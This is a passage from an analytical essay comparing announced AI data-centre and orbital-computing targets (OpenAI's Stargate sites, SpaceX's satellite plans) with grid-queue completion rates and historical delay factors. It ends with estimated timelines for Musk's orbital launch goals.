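| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2028 |
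| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown |

Stargate has about 1.2 GW of its planned 9.3 GW (13%) running 22 months after the announcement, unless another site opened early. To finish on Epoch AI's dates, it has to grow 2.8-fold a year for about two years. OpenAI's total capacity has recently grown at a similar rate, so this is demanding but possible.

Some target dates have already moved. OpenAI announced that Milam County and Lordstown could together reach 1.5 GW by 2027, but Epoch AI doesn't expect Milam County to be complete until late 2028. At Shackelford County, the developer's first permit for gas engines covered 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. Texas approved a replacement permit covering 2,582 MW on 19 November 2026, after a two-month pause in such permits, according to Thomas (2026) in Cleanview's newsletter. The state's governor-elect has promised to pause data-centre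 permits again.

The announcements keep growing. In August, OpenAI leased a further 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease is as large as Stargate's entire original goal, and OpenAI signed it when only about half of Abilene was running.

For American data centres in general, analysts disagree even about what share is under construction. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that developers had started building only about 5 of the 12 GW due in 2026. SemiAnalysis replied that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. The two firms disagree about construction that satellites can see today, so forecasts based on announcements must be far less certain.

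### What happens to projects in the grid queue

Proposed power plants have a much longer record. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks requests to connect new plants and batteries to the American grid. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. Developers had withdrawn 75%, and 12% was still pending.

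Developers completed 32% of the gas plants and 14% of the solar projects for which they made requests to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2018, according to PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* (2025).

A signed connection agreement makes completion more likely, but developers still withdraw more than 40% of projects that have one. Projects close to completion are more reliable. According to the EIA, American developers had added about 22 GW of capacity in 2025 by the middle of the year and planned another 42 GW by December. They delivered about 31 GW of the planned 42 GW, or 74%.

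| Stage a project has reached | Share completed |
|---|---|
| Request to connect | 13% so far |
| Signed connection agreement | Under 60% |
| Due to open within six months | About 74% |

At the end of 2025 the queue held 2,061 GW, including 536 GW with a signed or draft agreement. If developers withdraw at least 40% of that 536 GW, they will build at most about 320 GW of it, or six years of additions at the 2025 pace. The rest of the queue could add more, but the median project now takes over three years to get an agreement.

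Data centres may do better than the 13%. A request to connect a power plant costs fairly little, and developers often file several for one project, then keep the best. A data centre that is under construction and has chips on order has passed most of the points at which developers give up. But the 10 GW campus that OpenAI leased in August is at a much earlier stage, and SpaceX's licence for a million satellites is even more like a connection request. Both companies have permission or an agreement to build, but they still have to raise most of the money.

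### The prospectus and the interviews

Musk has already begun to move his orbital dates toward those in SpaceX's prospectus. His June target was a launch rate of 1 GW a year by the end of 2027, while the prospectus gave "as early as 2028" for the first AI satellites.

He gave another date in a post on 24 August, saying that a system designed with Nvidia would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, "with significant scale in 2028" (quoted in Ehsan, 2026, *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*). Ehsan argues that this date and the one in the prospectus differ by at least a year, but the gap could be much smaller, since December 2027 and early 2028 are only weeks apart.

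The August post is harder to reconcile with Musk's June target. A first launch in the fourth quarter leaves at most three months to reach a rate of 1 GW a year, and "significant scale in 2028" suggests that he no longer expects to reach that rate so soon. The satellite has reportedly become more powerful, which would help a little. Ehsan puts its peak power at 250 kW, compared with the 150 kW reported elsewhere, so 1 GW a year would take about 330 satellites a month instead of 550.

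SpaceX's construction plans also point to later dates. It has announced a $100 billion spaceport in Louisiana, where it expects to start building in 2027 and launching no earlier than 2029. Musk's schedule has Starship flights rising from about 83 to 830 a month in 2029.

The filing and the interviews differ partly because of the law. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) explains that American law requires a company selling shares to list its risks, to inform investors and to protect the company from later lawsuits. Investors who lose money can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Listed companies have some legal protection for their forecasts, but it doesn't cover a first public share sale. Lawyers therefore remove any date the company can't defend.

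Musk has reasons to give early dates in interviews. An early date can attract engineers, suppliers and investors, and missing one has done him little harm. In January 2026 he called AI data centres in space "a no-brainer", but SpaceX warned in its prospectus that they "may not achieve commercial viability".

Publicity during a share sale has legal limits too. SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a notice about its offer to British investors, tells them to read the preliminary prospectus before investing. Where SpaceX's publicity differs from the prospectus, the company has asked investors to rely on the prospectus.

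The prospectus has also been more accurate so far. SpaceX said in it that it expected Starship to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, and Starship did so in September. This is only one case, and the forecast was for a few months ahead, with a rocket the company had been testing for three years. But the result suggests that "as early as 2028" is a serious estimate and not just legal caution.

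### Is a missed target still informative?

A company can miss an enormous target and still do something large. In its best year, Tesla reached 9% of its goal of 20 million cars, which made it one of the world's biggest makers of electric cars. If SpaceX launched a tenth of its 100 GW goal each year, it would add 10 GW a year, more than half of the 17 GW of IT power a year that the whole AI industry was selling at the end of 2025. Nishball and colleagues think the market for orbital data centres could reach the high hundreds of gigawatts a year, but only if construction on the ground stalls.

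But this defence assumes partial success is possible. A carmaker can make a profit selling far fewer than 20 million cars a year. Orbital computing needs very cheap launches, and launches become cheap only if Starship flies often. A programme that stalled at 1% of the goal might never get its costs low enough to continue, so SpaceX could end up with a pilot fleet instead of a tenth of the target.

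A more cynical view is that such targets serve mainly to raise money. The timing supports this, since Musk published his schedule days before a share sale in which SpaceX sought about $75 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Epic Fundraising Campaign for AI Has Only Just Begun* (2026) describes him in "sales pitch mode", comparing SpaceX to the Union Pacific railway, which people had also called crazy.

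The comparison supports both views. The Union Pacific finished its part of the first railway across the United States in 1869 and went bankrupt in 1893. A target that raises money becomes easier to reach, so a sales pitch can be sincere and partly self-fulfilling.

SpaceX's spending is better evidence of its intentions. In 2025 it spent $3 billion on developing Starship, which it also needs for Starlink and Moon missions. Its AI division invested about four times as much, mainly in data centres on the ground. The Texas satellite factory and the Louisiana spaceport suggest that SpaceX plans to launch many computers. But at 2026 prices a gigawatt in orbit would cost about $134 billion, and the company has not yet committed money on that scale.

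### A rough delay factor

The median of the eight ratios is about 1.7, midway between the middle two, 1.6 and 1.8. It rises to 1.8 without Colossus and falls to 1.4 without both Starship targets. The next table multiplies the times in Musk's orbital schedule, counted from June 2026, by 1.7 and by 4.2, the ratio for the dozen Starship flights.

| Orbital launch rate | Musk's date | At 1.7 times as long | At 4.2 times as long |
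|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW a year | December 2027 | February 2029 | February 2033 |
| 10 GW a year | December 2028 | November 2030 | April 2037 |
| 100 GW a year | December 2029 | July 2032 | July 2041 |

A date between 2029 and 2033 is reasonable for the first step. It fits SpaceX's expectation of starting in 2028 and allows some time to increase the launch rate.

The factor of 1.7 is too generous for the later steps. Launches would still grow tenfold every 1.7 years, or 3.9-fold a year, while sales of AI chips have taken about 2.6 years to grow tenfold in gigawatts. The factor of 4.2 implies growth of 1.7-fold a year, slightly faster than solar power in its best decade. A delay factor measures how optimistic Musk has been about projects his companies eventually finished, so it can't account for a shortage of chips or money that none of those projects faced.

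The sample is also small, with only eight targets from five programmes, and because these are famous it may over-represent dramatic failures and successes. The ratio depends heavily on the starting date, as Tesla's 500,000-car target shows. When the deadline is short, a delay that would look ordinary in a ten-year plan can produce a huge ratio.

The measured delay for data centres also depends on the starting date. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as expected to reach 1 GW when counted from Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast, but only 1.1 to 1.3 times as long when counted from the start of land clearing.

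The lower range fits sites where construction has begun better. It implies a delay of about two to five months on a 16-month project. SpaceX's ground target of 13 GW by the end of 2027 would then slip into the first half of 2028, if the company has already found the sites, power and chips for all 13 GW.
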